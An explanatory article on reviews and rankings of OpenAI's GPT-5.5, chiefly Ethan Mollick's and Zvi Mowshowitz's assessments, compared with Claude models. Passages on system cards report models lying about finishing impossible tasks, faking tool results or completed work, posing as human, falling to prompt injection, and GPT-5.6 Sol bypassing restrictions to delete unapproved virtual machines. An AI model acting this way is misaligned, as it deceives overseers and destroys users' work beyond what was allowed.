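# How reviewers and leaderboards judged GPT-5.5

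## What was GPT-5.5, and which models was it judged against?

GPT-5.5 is a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to answer questions, write software and operate other programs. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released it on 23 April 2026. Its codename was "Spud", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*. Reviewers disagreed about how much of an improvement it was, and about whether it put OpenAI level again with Anthropic, the maker of the rival Claude models. Public rankings of AI models were also mixed.

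OpenAI was releasing models quickly when GPT-5.5 came out. GPT-5.4 had come out on 5 March, exactly seven weeks earlier, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, admitted to journalists that with so many models "it's probably getting hard to distinguish one from another", according to Goldman's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (2026). In September OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding app, on 14 October, and pointed Codex users to GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, according to Caijing's *GPT5.5将于10月14日下线* (2026). On that schedule, subscribers had GPT-5.5 for a little under six months. By late November GPT-5.6 also had a retirement date, and GPT-6.2 was rolling out to replace it, as Blake reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date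 for GPT-5.6* (2026).

OpenAI fully retrained the base model for GPT-5.5, for the first time since GPT-4.5, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*. A base model comes from the first and largest stage of training. It can continue a text but has not yet learned to follow instructions or use tools, which it learns in later stages. If so, the improvements in GPT-5 through GPT-5.4 came from those later stages or from partial retraining. The version number doesn't reflect this difference, since the step from 5.4 to 5.5 looks no bigger than the one before it.

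OpenAI pitched the model for office and technical work. The launch post, *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026), listed coding, online research, data analysis, documents and spreadsheets, and operating other software. According to OpenAI, users could hand the model a messy job with several parts and leave it to plan the work, carry it out and check the result.

A model that works through many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser is called an agent. The model cannot open a file or click a button by itself, so it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, carries out the actions it specifies and returns the results. Codex is one harness, and Claude Code is Anthropic's equivalent.

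### Versions and settings

The name GPT-5.5 covers three versions, and a reader of reviews has to know which one the reviewer used.

Most of the April reviews and later rankings concern the plain version of GPT-5.5, which ChatGPT's menu lists as GPT-5.5 Thinking. GPT-5.5 Pro was released the same day. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the launch, describes Pro as the same underlying model with a setting that uses extra computation in parallel while it works out an answer. According to OpenAI's reference page for developers, *GPT-5.5 Pro*, some requests take several minutes, and computer use (control of a screen, mouse and keyboard) is unsupported. Pro gives better answers on hard questions, but these limits mean it is not the stronger choice for every kind of agent work. OpenAI's launch table gives no Pro results for several of the agent tests.

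GPT-5.5 Instant, the quick model for everyday questions, came later, on 5 May. It replaced GPT-5.3 Instant as the default for all ChatGPT users, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026). There was no GPT-5.4 Instant; OpenAI had warned in March that its Instant and Thinking models would develop at different speeds. People who formed an opinion of "GPT-5.5" on a free account did so after 5 May and mostly used Instant, which is not the model that launch-week reviewers tried. Even paying users could be unsure which model had answered, because ChatGPT can pass a question from Instant to Thinking on its own. OpenAI notes on a help page that the user may see no sign of the switch when the reasoning is brief.

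At launch, OpenAI gave the plain version to ChatGPT subscribers on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, and GPT-5.5 Pro to the same groups except Plus ("Pro" is the name of both a subscription and a version). Codex users could also get GPT-5.5 on the Edu and Go plans. Free users got neither version that day. Developers who use the API, the interface through which their own programs send requests to a model, also had to wait, because OpenAI wanted additional safeguards in place first. Both versions reached the API on 24 April. Most outside testers run their tests through the API, so for the first day the public had chiefly OpenAI's own figures and the impressions of people to whom OpenAI had given early access.

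Users can also change how long the model works on a question. OpenAI's reasoning models write a long internal chain of thought before they answer, and the reasoning effort setting guides how long it is. *GPT-5.5*, OpenAI's developer page for the plain version, lists the levels as none, low, medium, high and xhigh ("extra high"), with medium as the default. Pro's lowest level is medium, and its default is high. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* says that lower effort gives faster answers and uses fewer tokens.

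Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a word, and developers bill API customers by the token. The amount of text in a token varies between models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it warned customers that the new model could split the same text into up to 1.35 times as many tokens as Opus 4.6 did. Raw token counts are therefore of little use for comparing models from different companies.

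Effort levels have the same problem. The xhigh setting is the highest for GPT-5.5, but for Claude Opus 4.7 it falls between high and max. The defaults also differ, with GPT-5.5 set to medium in the API and Opus 4.7 set to xhigh in Claude Code. Two people comparing "GPT-5.5" with "Opus 4.7" can therefore test quite different configurations without meaning to. Even a developer's own tables can mix effort levels. In its post on GPT-5.4, OpenAI compared that model at xhigh with GPT-5.2 at a slightly lower setting, and disclosed the difference in a note.

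### The rivals

Claude Opus 4.7 was the closest competitor. Anthropic released it on 16 April (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.7 with coding, visual reasoning improvements*, 2026), a week before GPT-5.5 came out. Anyone could use it through Anthropic's apps, its API or the big cloud services. It was aimed at much the same work as GPT-5.5, above all long and difficult coding jobs.

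GPT-5.5 was judged against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was two months older. Google released it as a preview on 19 February, without a date for general availability, according to Android Authority's *Gemini 3.1 Pro is here with better reasoning and problem-solving* (2026). This is why some rankings call it "Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview". Consumers, developers and businesses could all use the preview.

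The word "Preview" meant something very different in the name of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced this model on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and ruled out a general release for security reasons. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic feared what attackers would do with such a tool. It gave the model to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix their own flaws first. In June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic put the initial group at roughly 50 organisations and added about 150 more.

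When GPT-5.5 came out, Anthropic was selling Opus 4.7 to the public but not Mythos Preview, which it described as more capable. Anthropic had written on 7 April that Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model yet developed on a variety of coding tasks, but that claim did not cover GPT-5.5, which had not yet been released. OpenAI's launch table compares GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with Mythos Preview.

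Whether it is fair to leave out Mythos depends on what the reader wants to know. A firm choosing a model in April could not buy Mythos, so the table compares the right models for that firm. Someone who wants to know which company has got further in building AI needs Mythos in the comparison, but the evidence on it is thin because outsiders without access could not repeat Anthropic's measurements or have ordinary voters judge the model. GPT-5.5 could therefore be the best model available even if OpenAI is not ahead of Anthropic.

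The public models are an imperfect guide to the companies' abilities for other reasons too. Anthropic tried to limit Opus 4.7's skill at cyberattacks during training, so a security test of the model does not show the best that Anthropic could do. OpenAI also had unreleased variants. Its launch post credits a new mathematical proof to "an internal version of GPT-5.5 with a custom harness", which subscribers did not get.

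### Three kinds of evidence

The judgements of GPT-5.5 come from reviewers' own trials, scored tasks and users' votes. These measure different things, so a model can do well on one and poorly on another without anyone having made a mistake.

In a trial, a person gives the model a job and examines the result. Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, asked GPT-5.5 in Codex for an app that draws two curved surfaces, marks where they cross and converts the resulting curve into a standard equation. He wrote one prompt and had his app in 11 minutes. Such a trial is useful because the tester knows the subject and can tell good work from work that merely looks good. But it covers one task, which the tester picked, and often a single run. Another attempt might have gone differently, and a rival model might have done just as well.

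Many of the first trials came from people with early access, meaning they could use the model before its public release. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 such partners. Early access gives reviewers time for serious work, but the developer chooses who gets it and whom to quote in a launch post. The accounts in OpenAI's post are favourable, as one would expect. Some come from Nvidia, whose staff had tested the model for several weeks and whose chips OpenAI used to train and run it. The Bank of New York was in a better position to compare models because, according to Goldman, it tried GPT-5.5 in the same weeks that it had early access to models from Anthropic and other rivals.

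A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so every model faces the same work and the reviewer doesn't choose the tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, consists of jobs that a model has to complete at a computer's command line. A leaderboard ranks models publicly by their benchmark scores or by users' votes. Benchmarks allow repeated runs and large samples, which reviewers' trials rarely do. Their weakness is that scores also depend on the test conditions. OpenAI reported that an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, gained about nine percentage points on a test of operating a desktop computer once a new setting let it receive images at their original resolution, though its skill had not changed. The same post describes several complications in a test of web research. OpenAI had to block sites that contained the answers, and it blocked more sites between one model's test and the next.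 Its search tool and the web itself also changed in the meantime.

A scoring rule can also reward length instead of quality. HealthBench, a set of medical questions on which OpenAI tests its models, gives points for each useful item in an answer, so a longer answer has more chances to score. OpenAI now corrects for this. On the version for clinicians, an answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, and each additional 500 characters lowers the score by 1.47 points out of 100, so an answer of 3,000 characters loses nearly three points. Many benchmarks have no such correction, and readers can't tell from the final score alone whether one was made.

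Some leaderboards rank models by votes. Visitors to a voting site typically see two answers to the same request, without knowing which model wrote which, and choose the better one. The site calculates a rating for each model from many thousands of these choices. Because visitors bring their own questions, the range is wider than any test designer would think of, and nobody can prepare a model for the exact questions in advance. But votes only measure preference. People often ask a question because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard for them to notice when the more pleasant of two replies is wrong.

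## What did Ethan Mollick test, and why did he call it a big deal?

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was among the people OpenAI gave early access to GPT-5.5. He published his review, *Sign of the future*, on launch day in One Useful Thing, the AI newsletter he has written for more than three years. He thought the model was "a big deal" for three reasons. It indicated that AI was still improving rapidly, it was "just plain good", and even so, the frontier of AI ability remained jagged, meaning the model still failed at some things while doing others very well.

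The last reason makes sense as a warning, though it sounds more like a complaint. People who get good results from a model on most tasks may stop checking its work on the rest.

Mollick also admitted that he had trouble demonstrating the improvement quickly. Older models got sums wrong or miscounted the letters in a word, and anyone could see the failure in seconds. Newer models do these things easily, so he gave GPT-5.5 large jobs that only an expert, or at least a patient reader, can judge.

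### Models, apps and harnesses

Mollick wants people to stop thinking of AI as a single thing. He divides it into the model (such as GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7), the app a person opens (such as the ChatGPT website or Codex on the desktop), and the harness, which gives the model tools. He used the same scheme in February in *A Guide to Which AI to Use in the Agentic Era*, where his example was that using Claude Opus 4.6 in a chat window is a very different experience from letting it work alone for hours inside Claude Code.

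Mollick thought OpenAI had advanced in all three at about the same time. That is good for customers, but it makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from GPT-5.5 itself. If a job goes better in April than it did in March, the model may be smarter, or Codex may have better tools. Changing one part at a time would help separate these effects, for example by giving GPT-5.4 the same prompt in the same version of Codex. Mollick's review doesn't report a run like that.

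A good part of Mollick's review covers OpenAI's new image model, a separate system that GPT-5.5 can use as a tool. He gave it his long-running test for image generators, which is to ask for an otter on a plane using wifi. He got an otter scientist presenting the test, the first page of an academic paper about the test, and a gallery of labeled otter art in the styles of Klimt, Rothko and others. He said all this would have been impossible a few months earlier.

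In the comments on One Useful Thing, readers who looked closely at the images found mistakes. One pointed out that an image put the year 3800 AD before 3000 AD. Another noticed that a picture meant to show image generators improving over time had four well-drawn otters and no bad ones, above a grading scale that didn't correspond to anything in the picture.

### The harbour town

Mollick's simplest test was a coding challenge. He asked a range of models for a 3D simulation of a harbour town from 3000 BCE to 3000 AD. It had to be "procedurally generated", meaning that the program creates the town from rules instead of loading a designer's finished drawings. He also wanted it to look beautiful and to give him some control. He put every answer in an online gallery where readers could play with the towns.

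According to One Useful Thing, only GPT-5.5 Pro modelled a town that evolved. The other models just replaced the buildings with new ones over the years. Mollick thought the GPT-5.5 Pro town was better in every other way too. GPT-5.5 Pro took 20 minutes, about 40% less than the 33 minutes GPT-5.4 Pro took. He gives only one time for each model, so some of that difference could be chance.

This is the only test in the review that compares GPT-5.5 with other models, and it used the Pro version. Plus subscribers had only the standard version, so they could not assume they would get the same town.

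In his review, Mollick names four models in the comparison: o3, an OpenAI model that was a year old; Kimi K2.6, which he considered the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run); GPT-5.4 Pro; and GPT-5.5 Pro. He does not name a Claude or Gemini model among those that took the test. In an undated social media post, reproduced in PulseAugur's *AI Benchmark Tests 3D Simulation Generation of Evolving Harbor Town*, he called the prompt a "fun, oddly useful" benchmark and linked to a gallery of 20 models, again without listing them. We therefore can't tell whether he judged a town by Claude Opus 4.7 in April, and so whether he was ranking GPT-5.5 Pro above it.

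### The crowdfunding paper

Mollick's second trial was about crowdfunding, the subject he knew best of those he tested. He had done a lot of research on it in the early 2010s and still had hundreds of anonymised data files that he had never turned into a paper. The files included spreadsheets, Word documents and data from Stata, a statistics program. He opened Codex with GPT-5.5 and asked it to sort out the data, come up with a new and interesting hypothesis, test it with sophisticated methods and write an academic paper, including a literature review. Then he had GPT-5.5 Pro comment on the paper and gave the comments back to Codex. He used four prompts in total and did not edit the text himself.

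He reported that the works in the literature review and the statistics were all real. This is an improvement on earlier models, which often invented references. His criticisms were the kind a supervisor would make. He found the hypothesis not very interesting and had "standard concerns about causation", although the model had used advanced methods to address them. Such concerns are common with survey data because two things can rise together when a third drives both, and statistical methods only partly make up for the lack of an experiment.

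Mollick said he would have been very happy with the paper as the outcome of a second-year PhD project. He later calls it a "near PhD-quality paper", which sounds like a stronger claim. Both comparisons leave out the research design and data collection, which Mollick had already done and which would have taken up much of the project for a student starting from nothing. Still, he had put off writing this paper for about a decade, and the model gave him a respectable draft.

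### The role-playing game

For the third trial, Mollick asked Codex to invent a tabletop role-playing game like Dungeons & Dragons but set in its own fantasy world, with all the rules and tables players would need. He also told it to simulate people playing the game and revise the rules based on the results. Codex produced a 101-page illustrated PDF from this one request.

Mollick liked the setting, which he found novel, and said the rules "appear to make sense". He was right to be cautious, because the players were simulated, and he puts "playtested" in quotation marks himself. He doesn't mention a session with people, who tend to find loopholes and dull stretches that nobody planned for.

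The prose was worse, with faults Mollick recognised from earlier models: a tendency toward the uncanny, complicated ideas that don't pay off, too many ornate sentences, and characters who all talk in the same clipped way. It included the claim that "weather and architecture are the same argument at different speeds" and a character called Mara, a name he evidently sees in AI fiction all the time.

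### Where the jagged frontier comes from

Mollick attributed these faults to the "jagged frontier", the uneven boundary of what AI can do. The term comes from a 2023 experiment he ran with Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and other colleagues, with whom he shared credit for it in an interview with Sana Labs. The paper, *Navigating the jagged technological frontier*, appeared in a 2026 issue of the journal *Organization Science*, as cited in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026).

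*Harnessing Abundance* (2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some instruction in writing prompts. On 18 tasks that suited the model, such as generating ideas and dividing a market into segments, the consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of over 40% higher quality than those without it. On another task, which was beyond the model's abilities, the consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. The model gave them a plausible-sounding answer, and some of them adopted it without checking it against the data.

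The measurement itself is out of date. GPT-4 is several generations old, and nobody can predict where GPT-5.5 will fail from GPT-4's failures in 2023. The more lasting idea is that you can't reliably predict how well a model will do a job from how hard the job is for a person.

Mollick doesn't say so, but his GPT-5.5 examples show that the AI's strengths and weaknesses can appear in the same piece of work. In the 2023 experiment they were split between tasks, so a consultant could in principle learn which tasks to keep away from the AI. The crowdfunding paper, however, uses sound statistics to answer a dull question. The game's rules and prose also differ in quality, but they come in one attractive PDF whose layout gives no hint of this, so someone has to read all 101 pages to find out.

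Readers of One Useful Thing suggested what the weak parts have in common. One thought that models still struggle wherever nobody can verify the result. For example, a computer can check that a calculation runs but not that a hypothesis is worth testing. Another thought that models are weaker at judgement than at execution, and suspected that more computing power would not close the gap. Both ideas fit Mollick's examples, but three jobs are far too few to distinguish between them or to show that the gap is permanent.

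Mollick's trials also had no control group, so they illustrate the jagged frontier but don't measure it. The 2023 researchers could measure how much GPT-4 helped or hurt because other consultants did the same work without it.

### How much can the trials support?

Mollick is a good judge of the crowdfunding paper. He collected the data, he knows the field, and he was willing to call the hypothesis uninteresting in a review otherwise full of praise. But he is one judge, he chose the tasks, and he knew which model had done the work. A better test would have been to mix the paper in with a few by real second-year PhD students and ask other crowdfunding researchers to grade them all without knowing where each one came from. His "second-year PhD" rating is a useful expert impression, but another expert might have put the paper a year higher or lower.

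His claim that progress continues needs less support, because it only requires GPT-5.5 to be better than earlier models, and the town trial suggests that it is.

He also wrote that "capability gains appear to be accelerating" and that the leaps were growing with each release cycle. His trials can't show this, because that would require measuring at least three models on the same scale and finding that the later gain came faster than the earlier one, and Mollick gives no such scale. One of his readers argued that progress was slowing. Early 2025 had brought the first agents, the first version of Claude Code and o3, this reader wrote, whereas by April 2026 the way most people worked with models had barely changed for nearly six months. That argument is also flawed, because it counts new kinds of product and not how well the models do a given job. Mollick still held his view in June. In *The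 twilight of the chatbots*, Mollick (2026) told readers who felt that AI was accelerating that they were probably right, and pointed out that the leading American labs were releasing better models faster than ever. More frequent releases are some evidence of faster progress, but each release could also be a smaller improvement.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who found OpenAI competitive with Anthropic again, summarised Mollick's trials in *GPT-5.5 Capabilities and Reactions* and remarked that he saw no comparison with Opus, on these tasks or any others. In his review, Mollick mentions Opus 4.7 as an example of a model and calls Claude Code excellent, but he never reports what Opus did with the crowdfunding files or the game.

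Mollick can show that AI is still improving without testing Claude, but he would need that comparison to tell a reader which subscription to buy. According to gentic.news, he wrote on X that he had been using GPT-5.5 for several weeks and considered the Pro version the best model for hard problems at that point. He may well have compared it with Opus in those weeks, but his review doesn't include results that would let readers check that ranking.

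Mollick disclosed that he takes no money from OpenAI or any other AI lab and that OpenAI had not seen the post in advance. He also said he didn't know all the details of the launch and apologised for any errors. These disclosures and his complaints about the fiction make it hard to dismiss the review as advertising. Its bigger weakness is the small number of trials.

### How he ranked it later

Less than seven weeks after reviewing GPT-5.5, Mollick rated another model above it. On 9 June he wrote about Claude Fable, the first Mythos-class model Anthropic released to the public, which he had also used through early access. In One Useful Thing's *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, he reported that Fable outperformed "basically every other public model I have used by a considerable margin". He didn't name GPT-5.5, but it was public and he had used it, so the comparison includes it.

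One of Mollick's examples allows a rough comparison with the crowdfunding paper, which took four prompts. With one prompt and one piece of feedback, Fable wrote what he considered the most sophisticated social science paper he had yet seen from an AI. Mollick judged both papers, and the tasks were similar, but he doesn't say that Fable worked from the same data, so this is not a controlled comparison.

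Mollick also asked Fable for a map showing how far a traveller can get from a city in a given time. He had tried this on many earlier models, and none had done "an even halfway useful job". Fable looked up more than 2,200 flights, along with train timetables and road speeds, and built a working map, though at first it only estimated the travel times to remote places such as Greenland. In June, as in April, he found the frontier jagged, and Fable still wrote in what he called "the same weird style".

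By 23 July, when Mollick published his summer guide to choosing an AI on One Useful Thing, OpenAI had replaced GPT-5.5 with a newer model. For medical, legal and other high-stakes questions, he recommended Claude Opus, Claude Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol, with Sol set to at least the "High" thinking level. For serious work, he saw ChatGPT and Claude as the only two choices for most people, and he thought Google had fallen behind. The guide does not mention GPT-5.5. This is not a judgement on its quality, since it had been replaced, but Mollick's "big deal" verdict was out of date as buying advice after three months.

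## Why did Zvi Mowshowitz call OpenAI competitive with Anthropic again?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long newsletter reviews of major AI releases, compared GPT-5.5 with Claude shortly after the launch. He wrote that GPT-5.5 was the first model from outside Anthropic since Claude Opus 4.5 that he considered "a competitive choice outside of some narrow tasks like web search".

Mowshowitz thought GPT-5.5 should become people's main model for some purposes but not others, and he did not say that OpenAI led. He described it as "like GPT-5.4, only more so", with more raw intelligence and better results on well-specified coding and agent tasks. He also noticed that nobody at OpenAI had introduced it as the world's most powerful model, even excluding Claude Mythos Preview. He thought it reasonable to exclude Mythos for practical purposes, so his verdict covers the products people could buy.

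Mowshowitz counted from the release of Opus 4.5 because the model had impressed him so much. In *Claude Opus 4.5 Is The Best Model Available*, he told readers to make it their main model but not their only one, since others had specialised in areas where it was weaker. In April he put the time since then at "about four months", but it was five, as Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* dates the release to 24 November 2025. The error is harmless, but the period also includes GPT-5.4, which he had reviewed warmly in March.

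### Which jobs went to which model

When he wrote the review, Mowshowitz was splitting his work between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. His instinct was to use GPT-5.5 when he could specify a job well and only wanted the right answer. He went to Opus when he wasn't sure what he wanted, wanted a conversation, or had a job suited to Claude Code.

The split makes sense given his readers' most common complaint, that GPT-5.5 took instructions too literally. That literalness does no harm when the instructions are complete.

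Only days before, he had been using OpenAI's models for much less of his work. In *Opus 4.7 Part 2* he wrote that he would "definitely" use the new Claude model for coding, and he kept GPT-5.4 for web searches, fact checks and other "uninteresting" tasks. He therefore moved some of the more valuable work from Claude to GPT-5.5, and this is the most concrete meaning of "competitive" in his review.

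Mowshowitz quotes Dean W. Ball, a writer on AI policy, who divided tasks between models differently. Ball used GPT-5.5 in Codex for research code and Opus 4.7 for building apps. He also used Opus to restructure drafts and tidy citations, although tidying citations seems like a task with right answers. For research questions, he used GPT-5.5 Pro and a Gemini model.

Someone who uses both models has to pay for both and know in advance what kind of job each task is. But people often realize they left something out of their instructions only when they see the result.

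### How he reaches a verdict

Mowshowitz wrote in March, in *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*, that "Benchmarks have never been less useful for telling us which models are best." He still reads dozens of them for a general picture. But to compare the top models, he thinks one has to use them, talk to them, collect reports from other users and form an overall impression, which he calls a gestalt.

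GPT-5.5 placed first on some published tests and well behind Claude on others. The reactions Mowshowitz collected were also mixed. One user never wanted to use anything else, at least until the next big release. Another could find no difference from GPT-5.4. A third, who hadn't yet tried the model seriously, was confused because people on Twitter were praising it while colleagues harshly criticized it and went back to GPT-5.4 or Claude Code.

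Mowshowitz knows that such comments need discounting. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, his review of the next Claude model, he wrote that people "draw global conclusions from local data", and that seeing a pattern takes many reactions and good calibration. In his own posts, Eleanor Berger, the user who never wanted anything but GPT-5.5, in March called GPT-5.4 the best model available and in July called GPT-5.6 the best so far. She may have been right each time, but her praise for GPT-5.5 is weaker evidence than the same words from someone who usually prefers Claude.

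Mowshowitz wrote in his post on the system card that Anthropic's approach of trying to give a model good character is correct and that OpenAI's more rule-based approach is wrong. His finding that OpenAI had caught up for some purposes goes against his leanings, so it deserves some extra weight. His preference for Claude in conversation deserves less weight because it agrees with his view of the company.

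Another drawback is that nobody can repeat Mowshowitz's method, because he prints the reactions for readers to examine but weighs them in his head. The review also doesn't describe trials of his own in as much detail as Mollick gave. When he says which model he uses, he is describing a habit only a few days old.

### The reader poll

Mowshowitz regularly asks his Twitter followers which models they use. After GPT-5.5 came out, respondents favoured Claude over GPT by roughly two to one, both for coding and for everything else, and far fewer chose Gemini than before.

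Mowshowitz presumes that his followers lean towards Claude, and that this bias is consistent from poll to poll. If he is right, the two-to-one figure is a poor guide to what the public uses, but changes between polls are still informative. After combining some of the answer options, he found the result similar to the one he got just after GPT-5.4.

He also asked who had switched, and about equal numbers had moved to Claude and to GPT, even though GPT-5.5 was new and Claude Code had been having problems. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that GPT's real share was somewhat higher than his other polls indicated. But the result hardly suggests that people were rushing to OpenAI. If everyone who switched had come from the other company, the moves would have roughly cancelled out. Some of them presumably came from Gemini.

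The March poll had gone better for OpenAI. Among followers who chose GPT for coding at the time, 40% said they were switching to it because of GPT-5.4. Mowshowitz called this "a very good result". He assumed that almost nobody had switched away from GPT, so the comparison with April is rough. But nothing in his polls suggests that GPT-5.5 won over more of his readers than GPT-5.4 had.

### What he made of the system card

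In an earlier post on OpenAI's system card, Mowshowitz concluded that GPT-5.5 was unlikely to bring big new risks and that its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers and users intend) was similar to that of earlier models. He saw a small additional risk from its improved ability to act as an agent, including by operating a computer.

The overall result was "similar" because some behaviors improved and others got worse. On a sample resembling real use, GPT-5.5 was much less likely than its predecessor to pass off partial work as complete or make up tool results, but it more often pretended to be human or gave overconfident answers. OpenAI suspected its measurement had produced false alarms and planned to investigate. Mowshowitz replied that until a company has investigated, it has to assume the worst.

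He was also unhappy with a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. GPT-5.4 had resisted 99.8% of the time, which he thought too high for a realistic test. GPT-5.5 resisted 96.3% of the time, so failures rose from 2 in 1,000 to 37 in 1,000. In another test by the outside evaluator Apollo Research, GPT-5.5 lied about having finished an impossible programming task 29% of the time, more often than earlier models.

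The cybersecurity results resemble his division of labour. Mowshowitz judged GPT-5.5 very good at any isolated, well-specified step of an attack, and noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had found it level with Mythos on narrow tasks, within the margin of error. But he thought it could not plan and combine the steps as Mythos could. This matched OpenAI's own test, in which GPT-5.5 made progress on real software but never produced a complete working attack by itself.

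Mowshowitz's main complaint was how little OpenAI disclosed. He had just read Anthropic's documents for Mythos and Opus 4.7, and found OpenAI's "stingy" and incurious by comparison. For example, OpenAI showed GPT-5.5 Pro well ahead of GPT-5.4 on several tests but left out GPT-5.4 Pro, so readers couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the new model and how much from Pro's extra computation. He wanted the labs to run all of one another's tests, which would also allow direct comparisons between companies.

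Mowshowitz admitted that he was not confident these tests would catch a new danger. Here too he relied on his overall impression, including how people were reacting to the model. One commenter objected that OpenAI's frequent small releases make those reactions useless as a warning, because no single step is large enough to provoke a strong one. This is a good objection about safety, but it weakens his product comparison less, since users can give GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 the same job and compare the results.

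### Had OpenAI already caught up in March?

In his March review, Mowshowitz wrote that GPT-5.4 "puts OpenAI back in the game". He felt that Opus 4.6 had until then dominated OpenAI's models for all but narrow uses. He had found it quite useful to ask both GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 any question that needed more than a quick answer, and he recommended that readers try this too. His March assessment is hard to reconcile with what he said in April, that nothing from outside Anthropic had been competitive since November except for narrow tasks.

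This is partly because Claude improved in between. Once Opus 4.7 was out, he called it "very much the best choice right now, for most purposes", and went back to using GPT-5.4 for searches and fact checks. He may also have meant something stricter by "competitive" in April. In March he was using GPT-5.4 mostly as a second opinion and had not coded anything since it came out, but in April GPT-5.5 was his first choice for a whole class of work.

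The media company Every dated OpenAI's comeback to March. Its *Vibe Check* (2026) of GPT-5.4 was headlined "OpenAI is Back" and said the competitive balance in coding was shifting back towards OpenAI. Kieran Klaassen, the team's most devoted Claude Code user, agreed and was using GPT-5.4 daily, though he wouldn't call it the best model. The reviewers also found that GPT-5.4 did tasks wrongly and then lied about it. Seven weeks later, Every's *Vibe Check* of GPT-5.5 said that with GPT-5.4, OpenAI "had already made a strong case that it was competitive again."

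The research firm SemiAnalysis dates OpenAI's return to competitiveness to April. Its *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* says that OpenAI's coding model had not been world class on most measures since Opus 4.5, but that with GPT-5.5 it had "arrived at the frontier".

Mowshowitz's posts fit a gradual return by OpenAI better than a sudden one in April. GPT-5.4 made OpenAI's models worth consulting again, Opus 4.7 put Anthropic clearly ahead for about a week, and then he moved part of his daily work to GPT-5.5. "Competitive again" fairly describes that last step, but "the first time since Opus 4.5" suggests OpenAI had been uncompetitive for longer, and more completely, than his March review did.

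### The forecast about GPT-5.6

Mowshowitz included a detailed reaction from a user called sdmat, who had spent a couple of days with GPT-5.5. Sdmat found it much stronger in basic ability but less polished, and compared the change to exchanging an experienced colleague for a prodigy a couple of years into a career. According to sdmat, GPT-5.5 would explain the perfect approach when asked how to do something, but often wouldn't think the same problem through when it came up in the middle of a job. Sdmat blamed limited post-training (the training done after the base model) and expected GPT-5.6 to complete that work "in a month or two" and deliver "autopilot on hard tasks".

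Mowshowitz wrote that if the idea was accurate, GPT-5.6 should be a big deal. He had himself wondered whether the new base model had mainly brought raw intelligence and practical improvements would come later.

About five weeks after GPT-5.5's release, Mowshowitz called Anthropic's newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, "the best one currently available". This was consistent with his April verdict, because he had never ranked GPT-5.5 first. Dan Shipper, Every's chief executive, also preferred Opus 4.8 as a model, but he kept GPT-5.5 as his default for everyday use because he thought Codex was a far better harness than Claude's desktop app.

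The timing of sdmat's forecast was nearly right. OpenAI began previewing GPT-5.6 in late June but limited access at the Trump administration's request, according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026). General release followed on 9 July, eleven weeks after GPT-5.5.

In *GPT-5.6*, his post on the new system card, Mowshowitz agreed with OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, was "a step function better" than GPT-5.5, though he ranked it below Mythos. He again found that OpenAI disclosed less than Anthropic.

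The "autopilot" part of the forecast fared worse. OpenAI advised users to supervise Sol during long coding jobs, and Mowshowitz objected that people increasingly don't, because the point is not having to. The worry was that Sol did more than users asked, whereas GPT-5.5's users had complained that it did only what they literally asked. In about 1 in 400 simulated coding tasks, Sol got around a restriction in a way that a reasonable user would strongly object to. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work.

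His full verdict came in *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*. He called Sol excellent and gave it the edge for practical tasks, including web search and computer use, but he still considered Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 "the best" model. When he asked both to edit the post, Fable made some good points and was almost always right. Sol gave many more notes, argued with him and suggested replacing his style with its own, so he felt he couldn't trust it.

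Mowshowitz kept the division of labour from April when the models changed. He now recommended Fable for planning and open-ended judgement, and Sol for jobs where "it is known what to do". Some of his readers had switched entirely to Codex and Sol, which he thought was clearly a mistake unless they couldn't afford both subscriptions.

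## What did developers and office users find in daily work?

Mowshowitz gave well-specified jobs to GPT-5.5 and open-ended ones to Claude. Some professional users did much the same within a single project, starting with Claude and finishing with GPT-5.5.

### Claude first, then Codex

SemiAnalysis had a reputation for promoting Claude, and its reviewers joked about this. Before GPT-5.5, nearly all of its engineers coded with Claude alone. They used OpenAI's models mainly for web research in ChatGPT and inside other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. After a few weeks of early access to GPT-5.5, most of them were alternating between Claude and Codex, depending on the task and the editor they preferred.

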